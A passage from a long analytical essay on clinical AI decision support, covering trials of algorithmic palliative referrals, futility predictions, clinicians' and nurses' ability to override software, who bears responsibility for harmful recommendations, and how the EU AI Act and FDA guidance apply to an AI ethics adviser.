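In a Tennessee trial, recommendations went ahead unless clinicians acted to stop them. In *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) randomised 15 community clinics that treated 562 patients with advanced lung or digestive cancers. The program gave each patient points for risk factors from national guidelines. People wrote this scoring rule, and the paper does not describe it as machine learning, but it raises the same questions about authority.

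When a patient reached the cut-off, the treating clinician received a message explaining why the patient should see a palliative care specialist. If the clinician did not object within 48 hours, a nurse coordinator phoned the patient and used a script to offer an appointment. Clinicians who did object were asked to reply with a reason, which the researchers call accountable justification.

Clinicians opted out for 31 of 296 patients, most often because they thought the symptoms were too mild, it was too early or the patient's circumstances were an obstacle. Of the other 265 patients, 166 accepted the offer. In these clinics, 44 percent of patients saw a palliative care specialist within 12 weeks, compared with 8 percent in clinics without the default. Among patients who died, 6.5 percent received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 16.1 percent in clinics without the default.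 Quality of life did not clearly improve, but only 78 patients completed a follow-up questionnaire at 24 weeks.

Some clinicians who didn't opt out may have agreed with the referral, and others may have been too busy to read the message, so the low opt-out rate doesn't show that clinicians agreed with nine referrals out of ten. Counting their silence as consent is acceptable here because the patient could still say no and an unnecessary appointment does little harm. Withdrawing a ventilator by default unless someone objected within 48 hours would be indefensible, however accurate the prediction.

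The two professions also had different roles in the trial. The treating oncologist or advanced practice clinician could stop the referral, while the nurse coordinator carried it out and used the score to decide how urgent the appointment was. The procedure gave her no way to stop a call she thought came at a bad time.

### Declaring treatment futile

Predictions of death could have much larger consequences if hospitals used them to judge whether treatment was futile. In 2026, *Integrating rapid response systems and patient centered goals of care discussions* proposed that emergency teams on the wards use predictive models to find patients with little chance of surviving with an acceptable quality of life. The aim would be to improve conversations and avoid "potential futile escalations of care". According to the paper, no automated tool has yet been validated for this purpose in patients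 who have suddenly deteriorated.

One obstacle is that people mean different things by "futile". According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, some define it by a low chance of benefit, while others apply it to treatment that would work but leave the patient with a poor quality of life. Any numerical cut-off, whether 1 percent or 0.01 percent, is arbitrary, and a patient facing certain death may reasonably want a treatment that almost never works. Doctors also sometimes call treatment futile when their real reason for stopping is its cost. A program's score could make this easier, because a family will find a number harder to dispute than a doctor's reluctance.

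The paper also warns of self-fulfilling prophecies. Suppose that 10 of every 100 patients with a condition would survive if doctors continued treatment. Doctors think the outlook is poor and stop treating 50 of the 100, without knowing who the survivors would be. All 50 die, and about 5 of the other 50 survive. A program trained on the hospital's records would put the chance of survival at 5 percent instead of 10. If the hospital regards anything below 8 percent as futile, it will stop treating all such patients. They will die, and the new records will seem to confirm the program's prediction.

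Field data on a program's accuracy are harder to trust when its predictions influence treatment. If a team withdraws the ventilator because a program predicts death, the patient's death counts as a correct prediction. Researchers could partly correct for this by recording why each patient died and excluding or adjusting for deaths that followed withdrawal, but they would still have to estimate what would have happened to those patients if ventilation had continued.

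*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* nevertheless concludes that AI could help, depending on its design and regulation, since doctors already make these judgments inconsistently. Its most modest proposal is an online platform that lists what the family and the doctors agree and disagree about. For the woman on the ventilator, it could separate disagreement about her chance of recovery from disagreement about what she meant by "prolonged". It would also have to treat her goals as uncertain. Her written preferences are eleven years old, and the paper cites research suggesting that only about 70 percent of patients' preferences for end-of-life care remain stable.

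### What staff say in interviews

The interview studies come closest to ethical advice when they cover rationing. For *Ethical implications of AI-driven clinical decision support systems on healthcare resource allocation* (*BMC Medical Ethics*, 2024), Elgin and Elgin interviewed 23 physicians, nurses, administrators and medical ethicists in Turkey about AI systems that help decide who gets scarce care. The participants thought these systems could make hospitals more efficient, but feared that they would worsen inequalities and draw attention away from the individual patient. They also wanted models that staff could interpret, and expected professional roles to change.

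Elgin and Elgin chose their five themes, including transparency, before the interviews, so the study shows what staff think about transparency when asked, but not whether they would have raised it themselves. Participants had to be familiar with AI decision tools but did not need to have used one, so some may have been describing what they expected.

Nouis, Uren and Jariwala (2025) spoke to 40 people in one National Health Service trust in England for *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*. Clinicians felt ultimately liable for what happened to patients, yet they relied on AI output and did not know who would be responsible if a system malfunctioned. They found opaque models hardest to trust in rare or complex cases. This suggests that staff would also find such models hard to trust for ethical advice, which they would mostly seek in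 unusual cases.

The trust's staff mainly described laboratory tests and imaging. Of the 28 clinicians in the study, 17 were scientists or technicians, six were doctors and only two were nurses. The study is therefore not a reliable guide to what bedside nurses think.

*Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* (Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues, 2025) describes authority in more detail, based on interviews with 30 clinicians who look for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Most worked in Australia or New Zealand, and 25 had used AI imaging tools at work or in studies. Seven were melanographers, who photograph and screen patients' skin and often have a background in nursing.

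Some of the clinicians said they treated AI as one tool among many, and one dermatologist said that colleagues turned off a program that circled every tiny change. Others consulted it after reaching a decision, or used it as a second opinion in the few cases they could not settle. Clinicians could also use it as an expert guide before deciding.

Participants thought that inexperienced clinicians might benefit most from using AI as an expert guide, but would also be the least able to recognise its mistakes. A junior doctor who consults a program for expertise she lacks has no obvious grounds for overruling it, and may come to feel obliged to follow its advice. Experienced clinicians had grounds for overruling AI, but they often used it only to reassure themselves about a decision they had already made.

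Consulting the program after making one's own judgment follows Kempt and Nagel's advice, but a clinician who looks only for reassurance may not take a conflicting answer seriously. Similarly, senior staff might cite an AI ethics adviser when it agrees with them, and junior staff might defer to it.

These participants came from the researchers' professional networks and their contacts, so they probably knew more about AI than most clinicians. They were also discussing a diagnosis that a laboratory can check by examining tissue. But one melanographer pointed out that the software cannot feel whether a patch of skin is rough or ask whether it itches, and this limit applies to ethical advice too. The nurse's information about the woman on the ventilator, for example, came from being in the room and talking with her.

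### What patients want to know

Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026), in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, interviewed 20 members of patient and family advisory councils in an American hospital network. In a survey beforehand, council members agreed that all patients should know how AI is used in their care (average 4.48 on a 5-point scale). They were fairly neutral about a right to opt out (3.33) and firmly rejected giving AI sole responsibility for treatment decisions (1.38). In the interviews, they wanted the clinician to explain the AI's role and make the final decision, and they wanted to hear about AI well before a crisis.

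Stein and colleagues propose three levels of patient involvement, depending on the risk. Patients would only be told about some uses of AI, would have to agree informally to others, and would have to give formal consent to the riskiest. An ethical recommendation about life support would presumably require formal consent. In the ventilator case, the hospital would need the daughter's formal consent, and ideally should have told the patient about such programs when she was admitted.

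They also argue that clinicians need not tell patients when they override AI. Doctors often reconcile a scan with a conflicting blood test without describing every step, and the participants had said they trusted their clinician to decide. This is reasonable for a false alarm on a scan but less convincing for ethical advice. If the daughter hears that the AI and the clinician disagree about whether to withdraw treatment, she may learn that the decision is close and that her mother's values could settle it. The participants also wanted clear protocols for handling disagreements between AI and clinicians.

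The sample was 95 percent white and highly educated, and people who volunteer for hospital councils may trust hospitals more than others do. Stein and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first coding of the interviews and to suggest themes. In a check on three transcripts, its codes matched those of human coders only fairly well, about as well as the human coders' codes matched each other.

Practice can differ from these expectations. Ethics boards waived informed consent in the Pennsylvania and Tennessee trials because the risk to patients was minimal. Waiving consent may be right for a prompt to have a conversation, but it means that a patient could have had the conversation without knowing that an algorithm had put her on a list.

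### Who can override, and at what cost

The most direct evidence on nurses' freedom to disagree comes from an August 2026 survey of 202 nurses by the market research company Black Book. Only 38 percent felt safe overriding AI, according to TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI*. Fifty-seven percent said they had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions, and 58 percent spent more time explaining their decisions to managers or to quality, IT and compliance staff. Fifty-one percent said their hospital used AI data in performance reviews or coaching, and 56 percent said managers treated AI output as objective even when it lacked context.

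If the 202 nurses were a random sample, the true share who feel safe would probably be between about 31 and 45 percent. TechTarget does not say how Black Book selected them, so the real uncertainty is larger. The tools were mainly record systems, risk alerts, staffing software and automated note-taking. TechTarget does not break down the 38 percent by tool, and a nurse may feel safe ignoring a fall alert but not a staffing score, or the reverse.

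*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes nurses who have to use untested tools without guidance on who is responsible for errors. The report was published by the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre critical of the AI industry. According to the newspaper El Financiero, Wells and Park held eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses in six American states between April and June, and a workshop with about 60 nurses in September. All the participants belonged to National Nurses United, a union that has campaigned against hospitals' use of AI. They are hardly a neutral sample, although the union does not reject AI altogether, as Mills Rodrigo (2026) points out in *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*.

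The report's clearest dispute about overriding software is over shift schedules, not patients' treatment. HCA Healthcare, a large hospital company, uses a scheduling program called Timpani in more than 130 hospitals. A psychiatric nurse in Missouri said that nobody at his facility could change its schedules, and that staff could reach the team in charge only through the app. HCA replied that its nursing leaders can change or override a schedule when patients' needs require it. It also objected that comments from 16 union-affiliated people are not a reasonable way to measure the tool's effect.

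HCA is right that 16 nurses cannot show how common a problem is, and Wells and Park acknowledge this. But both accounts may be true. A manager's power to override a schedule does not help a night nurse who cannot reach the manager or does not know the power exists. Scheduling also has ethical consequences. The nurses said the program had once left an intensive care shift badly understaffed, and staff on such a shift have to decide whose care can wait.

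No study seems to have asked nurses and physicians the same questions about overriding the same tool. The separate reports do suggest a difference in what it takes to depart from the software:

| Tool | Who can depart from its output | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality prompts (Manz and colleagues) | Physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Tick a box, or do not hold the conversation |
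| Default palliative referrals (Parikh and colleagues) | Treating oncologist or advanced practice clinician | Reply within 48 hours, with a reason on request |
| Melanoma imaging (Partridge and colleagues) | The clinician examining the patient | Rely on own judgment, or turn the AI off |
| Various hospital tools (TechTarget) | Nurses, though only 38% feel safe doing so | Extra documentation, according to 57% |
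| Shift scheduling (El Financiero) | Nursing leaders, according to HCA | A request through the app, according to one nurse |

The division seems to depend on whether a clinician can make the decision that the software is advising on, rather than strictly on whether they are a nurse or a physician. Nurse practitioners, who have advanced training and can often order treatment themselves, had the same right to opt out as the oncologists in Pennsylvania. Most bedside nurses cannot make the decision themselves, so they have to persuade someone else or explain themselves afterwards.

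Physicians face pressure as well. The Pennsylvania oncologists could turn off the text messages, but the weekly email still compared them with their colleagues. In one of the hypothetical cases by Collins and colleagues, an AI tool rates a patient at high risk of suicide and recommends a psychiatric hold, but the primary care doctor disagrees. Hospital policy gives the doctor the final say, but the doctor still worries about liability for ignoring the tool. The English clinicians who felt ultimately liable had a similar concern. In the nurses' survey, the pressure comes more from managers and performance data, although the published figures do not show how many nurses feared discipline or had faced it.

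In May 2026, the American Nurses Association (2026) published the conclusions of an expert meeting. The main risks identified there included unclear accountability and the erosion of professional judgment through overreliance on AI. The association called for nurse-led guardrails. For ethical advice from AI, one such guardrail could let any nurse add missing information to a case and require the physician to respond before acting on the recommendation.

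A written right to object may not be enough if nurses expect trouble for using it. In the Black Book survey, 33 percent of respondents said they were less willing to report a near miss, a mistake that someone catches before it harms a patient. Hospitals rely on these reports to find faults in their systems. If the nurse in the ventilator case stopped a withdrawal because the program had never received the patient's remark, that would be a near miss. The hospital would learn of the missing field only if she felt safe enough to report it.

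## Who is held responsible when the advice was wrong

Suppose the nurse says nothing more, the physician orders the ventilator withdrawn, and the woman dies that afternoon. Some weeks later her daughter hears about the remark to the nurse and complains to the hospital. The woman's death cannot show whether the program's recommendation was right. But the recommendation did not take her remark into account, and people can agree that this was a mistake even if they disagree about how much the remark should have counted.

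An accountability gap exists when a decision causes harm and nobody can both explain it and fairly be held responsible for it. Here the developer chose the training cases and the fields on the form, and the hospital bought the program and told staff how to use it. The physician signed the order but could not change the program or find out how the directive affected its recommendation. Nobody, including the developer, may know how it did.

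### Nobody, the nearest person, or the easiest person to sue

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does. On his account, people are responsible for their actions only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely between alternatives. An ordinary machine comes with a manual describing how it will behave. If it behaves as described, the operator is responsible for the results, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is. But neither can predict what a machine will do if it keeps learning after delivery.

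Matthias gives the example of a program that checks biopsy images for lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. Its makers designed it to miss as few cancers as possible, so it will wrongly diagnose some healthy people. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the programmer for those errors if everyone knew the program's limits beforehand. Having an expert check every diagnosis would defeat the program's purpose, which is to serve places without experts. When an accident is nobody's fault, society can share the cost through taxes or insurance.

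Matthias's argument only partly fits an ethics adviser. METHAD learned its weights before testing and did not change them afterwards. The argument also mainly concerns machines that act without human intervention, whereas here a physician gave the order.

That physician may get more than a fair share of the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied well-known accidents involving automated systems, along with their press coverage, and found that responsibility can fall on a person who had little control over the system. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to a summary by EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography. On the ward, that operator could be the nurse who helped remove the ventilator.

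Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* why legal claims would also collect around clinicians. A "liability sink" draws in liability as a heat sink draws heat from a machine. In England, suing the clinician is easier than suing the software company, because a claim against the company requires the patient to identify and prove a defect in an opaque program, under product liability rules that predate modern software. The hospital usually pays, because employers are liable for their employees' negligence, but the patient must first establish that the clinician was at fault. If the clinician then tries to recover some of the money from the company, a contract may rule it out.

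Lawton and colleagues add that clinicians involved in harmful incidents can suffer depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress. Learning from the mistake often helps them, but that is difficult if nobody knows why the program made it. Tom Lawton, who runs clinical AI at a hospital trust, declares being "a potential liability sink" as a competing interest in the paper.

These accounts imply different remedies. Under Matthias's, the daughter would receive compensation without anyone being found at fault. Under Elish's, the investigators would look beyond the people at the bedside, and under Lawton's, developers and hospitals would share the liability. In the ventilator case, the last two seem more accurate, because several people made choices that led to the mistake.

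### The view that there is no gap

A physician who follows a guideline or an ethicist's advice still answers for the decision, and many people think the same applies to advice from a program. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 empirical studies, 27 of which discussed accountability. Thirteen papers held that the clinician remains responsible. Only two pointed out that vendors, developers and the people who design workflows increasingly influence decisions that clinicians answer for. These are the papers' positions, not findings, and most of the studies reviewed concerned diagnosis.

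Patients may want physicians to be held responsible. Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 patients and 11 physicians at a Belgian hospital for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*. Patients consistently placed responsibility with physicians, and one said there had to be "a physician behind it". However, a radiologist described being liable for a system that radiologists can neither modify nor audit.

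Ordinary responsibility is in one way easier to defend for ethical advice than for a scan. A radiologist may be unable to see what a program detected in an image, but the physician in the ventilator case could read the directive, ask the nurse and the daughter what the patient had said since, and reach a view without knowing how the program worked. The criticism is fair if the physician did none of this and relied on the program's agreement.

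The argument is less convincing when the hospital makes disagreement difficult or risky, or when the mistake is too small to notice in any one case, such as a slight bias against refusals of treatment.

### A chemotherapy dose before a jury

Following an AI system's advice may protect a physician in court. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, using an invented patient, Ella, who has ovarian cancer. Her physician consults an AI system that the hospital routinely uses. The system recommends either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one, the physician accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms Ella.

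Each participant read one of the four versions and imagined being a juror or, if they were a physician, a medical expert in Ella's lawsuit. They were told that the treatment had caused the harm, so they only had to judge whether the physician had acted reasonably. They rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

The analysis covered 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, who took part in 2023 and 2024. The researchers included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American juries weigh the testimony of experts hired by each side.

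A physician who rejects advice to give the standard dose gives a nonstandard one. Comparing acceptance with rejection therefore also compares two treatments, so the table groups the average ratings by the dose Ella received.

| Dose given | AI's advice | American adults | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard (accepted) | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Nonstandard (rejected) | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
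| Nonstandard | Nonstandard (accepted) | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | Standard (rejected) | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

American adults gave a rating 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose the physician gave, and 0.29 points higher when that dose was the standard one. When the AI recommended the standard dose, a physician who accepted the advice gained both increases, so accepting was rated 0.71 points higher than rejecting. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, a physician who accepted gained the first increase but lost the second. Accepting was then rated only 0.13 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

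German physicians rated a nonstandard dose 0.76 points higher if the AI had recommended it, but its support for a standard dose made no statistically significant difference. German adults rated a physician who gave the standard dose 0.30 points higher if the AI had supported it, but the AI's support made almost no difference to their rating of one who gave the nonstandard dose.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that all three groups judged it equally reasonable to accept or reject nonstandard advice. Their test for equality was loose, since it allowed differences of up to half a standard deviation (roughly 0.7 to 0.8 points), about the size of the gap they found for standard advice. The results for German physicians are compatible with an advantage of up to 0.67 points for accepting nonstandard advice.

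The American result repeats one from 2021 by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, though all three also worked on the new study and used the same scenario. The researchers excluded almost half of the American participants for failing attention checks or not finishing. Every average was above the scale's midpoint of 4, so participants did not judge even physicians who rejected standard advice to be clearly unreasonable. Real jurors would hear opposing experts and talk to one another before deciding.

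### A reason to comply

A physician who wants to avoid blame still has a reason to follow the program, above all when it recommends what most colleagues would do. The experiment took the harm to Ella for granted, but a physician's overall risk also depends on how often harm occurs:

risk of liability = chance of harm × chance that a court finds the physician liable if harm occurs

A physician could be less likely to be found liable if she follows a program's advice, even when that advice harms more patients than her own plan would. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the program's advice harms 10 of every 100 patients, and courts find physicians who followed it liable in 20 percent of those cases. Her own plan would harm only 8 of every 100, but courts would find her liable in 30 percent of those cases. Her risk of being found liable is then 2 percent per patient if she follows the program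 and 2.4 percent if she follows her own plan.

Some clinicians expect to practise defensively. One British general practitioner surveyed for *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine* feared that patients would sue if a doctor did not order tests that ChatGPT had suggested. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, three of 20 interviewees worried about the legal consequences of not following an AI tool's recommendation.

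Jurors might treat advice about a ventilator differently from advice about a dose. Oncologists have a standard dose to compare with Ella's, but medicine has no standard for weighing a directive against a later remark. The harm would also be in dispute, because the physician could argue that withdrawal gave the patient what she wanted. Jurors may credit software with expertise in drug doses but not in when to let someone die. Meincke and colleagues found a preference for human advisers, so a jury might blame a physician merely for consulting a program about a moral dilemma.

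The pattern could still apply if jurors regard following a written directive as standard practice. Both the directive and the program would then support a physician who withdrew the ventilator. A physician who waited another week because of what a nurse reported would have to explain that decision without that support if the patient suffered during the week. The experiment did not measure how people would judge the nurse.

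### Disagreeing with the program in the consulting room

In *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*, Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) describe how this pressure feels. Their British project, Shared CAIRE, put 21 doctors in simulated consultations with actors as patients. Each doctor saw three patients and decided whether to start insulin or, in obstetrics, whether to advise a caesarean. The researchers had written the supposed AI's output in advance and made some of it conflict with clinical guidance.

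In one scenario, the AI recommended a vaginal birth for a woman whose scar from an earlier operation ruled it out. "It made me second guess myself quite a lot," one doctor said. The same doctor expected a panel of experts to blame the doctor, not the AI, if the advice led to the wrong decision. Another doctor felt pressed to start insulin but would have been comfortable with more lifestyle changes without the AI. Here the AI's advice matched clinical guidance, so the pressure may have been useful.

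Doctors may follow an AI tool's advice even when they think it is wrong, partly to protect themselves from blame. Lawton and colleagues call this "algorithmic deference". The doctor's doubt distinguishes it from automation bias. Better explanations would not necessarily help a doctor who already knows what is wrong with the advice.

All the doctors said they would be liable if a patient came to harm. Clinicians who later reviewed transcripts of the consultations were less sure. They held the clinician responsible in 30 of 67 answers, and in others said that responsibility depended on the harm or lay with the hospital trust. The report cites an Alan Turing Institute survey in which 54 percent of 929 doctors felt confident about ignoring AI advice they disagreed with. The simulations suggest that ignoring it is harder with a patient in the room. But the evidence of deference comes from interviews,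 which do not show how often deference changed a decision. No nurses took part as clinicians.

The doctors generally preferred a version of the tool that displayed relevant facts and risks without recommending anything. Lawton and colleagues want hospitals to use only tools of this kind until the law makes developers share liability. An AI ethics adviser could similarly list the considerations on each side, as Demaree-Cotton and colleagues suggested. Physicians would then have no verdict that they might later have to explain rejecting, but the list could still be incomplete. One obstetric doctor noticed that the AI had not accounted for a patient's trauma from her previous delivery. According to the report, an information tool can also become a recommending one if the hospital ties its output to a fixed protocol.

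Shared CAIRE's advice on disclosure is harder to apply to ethical recommendations. In most of the consultations the doctors did not mention the AI, and the report would leave disclosure largely to their discretion, except in some critical uses. If the ventilator team had chosen not to mention the program, the daughter could have complained about the physician and the nurse, but she would not have known to ask about the program.

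### The daughter's complaint

When the hospital investigates, the nurse can say what the patient told her and when. She remembers mentioning it at a handover, but the physician does not remember hearing it, and nobody wrote it down. She does not know whether the information would have changed the program's recommendation.

The physician can defend the withdrawal by pointing to the directive and the poor prognosis, but even an honest physician may be unable to say how much the program affected the decision. Many of Krügel and colleagues' participants probably did not notice that advice had influenced them.

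Managers can explain why the hospital bought the program and what they told staff about disagreeing with it. If the hospital kept no logs, they cannot say what the team entered or which version of the program was running. The developer knows which cases the program was trained on and why the form had no field for later remarks. With the original entry, the developer could rerun the case with the remark added. It could not show that the program had weighted the directive correctly, and it might refuse to disclose the weight.

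The investigators could easily blame the physician, whose name is on the order, or the nurse, who cannot prove that she spoke up. Either might deserve some criticism. But the hospital would then keep using the same form for its next patient.

### A record that would have helped

Strong and colleagues found only six studies that proposed measures for tracing responsibility, such as documenting when and how AI influenced a decision. For an ethical recommendation, the record would need to contain more than the program's output:

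| What to record | Who records it | What it would settle here |
|---|---|---|
| The facts entered, who supplied them, and anything the form had no room for | Whoever enters the case | Whether the remark reached the program |
| The physician's and nurse's views before they see the recommendation | Each of them separately | Whether the nurse raised the remark, and whether the physician's view changed |
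| The full output, with the program's version and settings | The software, automatically | Whether someone can repeat the case with the remark added |
| The decision, the reasons for it, and a reply to each objection | The physician | Why the directive outweighed the remark |
| Test results, instructions to staff and earlier overrides | The hospital | Whether staff were free to disagree, and whether similar mistakes had happened before |

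With this record, the investigators could rerun the case with the patient's remark added, several times if the program's answers vary. If the recommendation changed, the missing remark mattered, and the developer would have to answer for the form, the hospital for using it without checking what it left out, and the physician for any failure to respond to the nurse. If the recommendation stayed the same, the dispute would be about how much the remark should have counted, which an ethics committee could discuss without the program. The simplest part of the record, a line in the chart on the evening of the conversation, needs no software and would have let the whole team know what the patient said.

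Clinicians may welcome a record that protects them. In *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare*, one clinician wanted to have "documented" why they made a decision about a high-risk patient. Two of the 20 interviewees in *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* thought that AI tools could improve the documentation of reasons. With ethical recommendations, it would be a mistake for the program to draft the physician's reasons. Like the obstetrician who searched for a respectable reason for a caesarean, the physician could sign a good argument that had nothing to do with the decision.

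The kind of paperwork nurses reported in the Black Book survey can also push staff to accept the AI's recommendations. If they must give reasons only when they reject a recommendation, accepting it is the quicker choice at the end of a long shift. The hospital should ask for as much explanation for accepting a recommendation as for rejecting one.

Records from many patients could reveal a pattern that no single complaint would, such as a program recommending overriding refusals more often than the hospital's ethicists do. A physician who followed the program in one case could not have known this, but a hospital that had the records and never compared them would have much less of an excuse.

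## What laws and professional codes require

Legislators wrote the main laws on medical AI without ethical recommendations in mind. Whether one of those laws covers the program in the ventilator case depends mostly on whether advice to withdraw a ventilator counts as treatment advice. Several of the laws give information to hospitals but not to families, and most let a clinician disagree with software but do not stop her employer from punishing her for it.

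### Europe's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) sets its strictest requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. A system can qualify either because it is a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside body's approval, or because its use is listed in an annex to the Act. The listed uses include emergency triage and public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for healthcare.

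An AI system that gives ward staff ethical advice would usually be high-risk only if it were a medical device. Whether it is one depends largely on the purpose its developer states, such as diagnosing, predicting or treating disease. A developer could claim that its program gives moral guidance and does not treat patients, but a regulator could reply that advice such as "withdraw the ventilator" informs a treatment decision. If the regulator prevailed, the program would probably belong in the strictest class of device, which includes software that informs decisions that may cause death.

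The developer of a high-risk system must make its output clear enough for a hospital to interpret, and must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limits. The people who oversee the system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and the hospital must give them the training and authority to do so. The hospital must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. In the ventilator case, such logs might have shown the investigators what the team had entered.

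These duties help a nurse only if the hospital assigns her to help oversee the system, and it could give that role to the physician alone. The Act protects people who report breaches of it, but disagreeing with a recommendation is not reporting a breach. It does not specifically ban disciplining staff who override a system.

A patient's rights depend on why the system is classed as high-risk. If it serves a listed use, the hospital must tell people that the system helps make decisions about them, and anyone seriously harmed by a decision can ask for an explanation. Neither right applies to software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. A patient whom a triage program sent to the back of the queue would therefore have a right to an explanation, but the daughter would have no right to know why a program had recommended withdrawing her mother's ventilator.

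Even for listed uses, the hospital only has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, which amounts to disclosure plus some justification. It could probably provide both without knowing how the system had weighed the patient's directive.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The EU's 2026 Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices.

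A general language model does not become high-risk just because a nurse asks it about a patient, since its maker did not intend it for that purpose. But if a hospital made the model its official ethics adviser, and that use counted as high-risk, the hospital could take on a developer's duties.

### The American exemption for advice that staff can check

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device. Congress exempted some decision support in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's final guidance on the limits of that exemption. According to the transcript in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), software has to meet four conditions:

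1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart monitor's trace.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

The fourth condition gives developers a reason to show how their software works. A program that meets all four conditions is not classed as a device, but the same program would be if its workings were hidden.

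None of the guidance's examples involves an ethical dilemma. An AI ethics adviser with no medical purpose is not a device, so it needs no exemption. One that advises on treatment but returns only "withdraw" would have trouble meeting the third condition, because the FDA does not exempt software that gives a specific treatment directive. The agency does not intend to enforce its requirements against software that offers one recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, but in a real ethical dilemma at least two options are defensible.

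A program that listed withdrawal, continued ventilation and a one-week trial as options, with the considerations for each, would be more likely to qualify for the exemption. Demaree-Cotton and colleagues recommend a similar design, but their aim is to help people who disagree understand why they disagree.

The FDA recommends meeting the fourth condition with a plain-language account of the program's general method, the data behind it and the studies that tested it. The output should also flag missing or unexpected patient information. One example in the guidance is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases, but it still counts as a device, partly because the doctor cannot see which variables most influenced its suggestions.

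METHAD might do better because its users can inspect its inputs and weights, though it is unclear from the guidance whether agreement with ethicists would count as validation. Warnings about missing data would also be limited, since a program with no field for what a patient said after signing her directive could not warn staff that her remark was missing.

Meeting the FDA's recommendations would not answer Byrnes and Robinson's objection that a program's weights come without reasons.

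The FDA counts registered nurses as health care professionals, so a developer could design the explanation for the nurse as well as the physician. But software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers is a device, so a developer who wants the exemption has a reason not to address the program's advice to the daughter.

Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions also falls outside the exemption, because staff would not have time to review the basis for its recommendations. An ethics adviser sold for emergencies that leave no time to convene a committee would probably be a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has not said when a decision is "time critical".

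The guidance makes a similar distinction between prognostic tools. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against a program that helps with planning by estimating a patient's risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. It does intend to oversee one that guides immediate escalation of care by predicting death in hospital from near real-time measurements.

All of this concerns what developers may sell. The guidance does not require them to show the basis for a recommendation in any particular way, and the exemption does not protect a clinician who reviews that basis and disagrees.

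### Information for hospitals and protection from bias

Another federal rule covers the electronic record systems in which many hospital tools run. Since January 2025, certified record systems have had to let at least some users see information about the predictive tools that come with them, including the tools' intended use, training data, known risks and test results. The rule applies to tools that learn from data and produce a recommendation, so it would cover an ethics adviser that came with the record system but not a chatbot on a nurse's phone. In December 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed dropping these "model card" requirements to reduce the burden on developers, so a hospital that wants the information should also ask for it in its contract.

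The federal anti-discrimination rule has a wider reach because it applies to tools that support clinical decisions, whether or not they are medical devices. That would probably include an ethics adviser. *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, a position statement from the American Academy of Nursing (a separate body from the American Nurses Association), summarises the rule as requiring health programmes that receive federal funding to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk that "patient care decision support tools" will discriminate by race, colour, national origin, age, disability or sex.

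Age and disability are especially relevant to advice about life support. If a program recommended withdrawing it more often for older patients than for younger ones with the same prognosis and wishes, the hospital would have good reason to investigate. The rule allows some uses of age, which can matter medically, and does not require the hospital to explain an individual recommendation. The Academy adds that enforcement remains unclear and that many hospitals lack the expertise to audit their systems.

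A new California law, SB 503, will impose more specific duties from 1 January 2027. According to *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, developers must give hospitals documentation about training data, performance, bias and foreseeable risks. Hospitals must then monitor the tools and address any biased effects they find. Physicians and nurses will see the documentation only if managers pass it on.

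### Who has to tell the family

The daughter may have no right to hear about the program. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), the state's Medical Practice Act does not require physicians to tell patients that they use AI. When generative AI writes a message to a patient about clinical information, a separate California law requires the message to include a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it. A physician who recommends withdrawal to the daughter in person needs no disclaimer, even if the recommendation came from a program.

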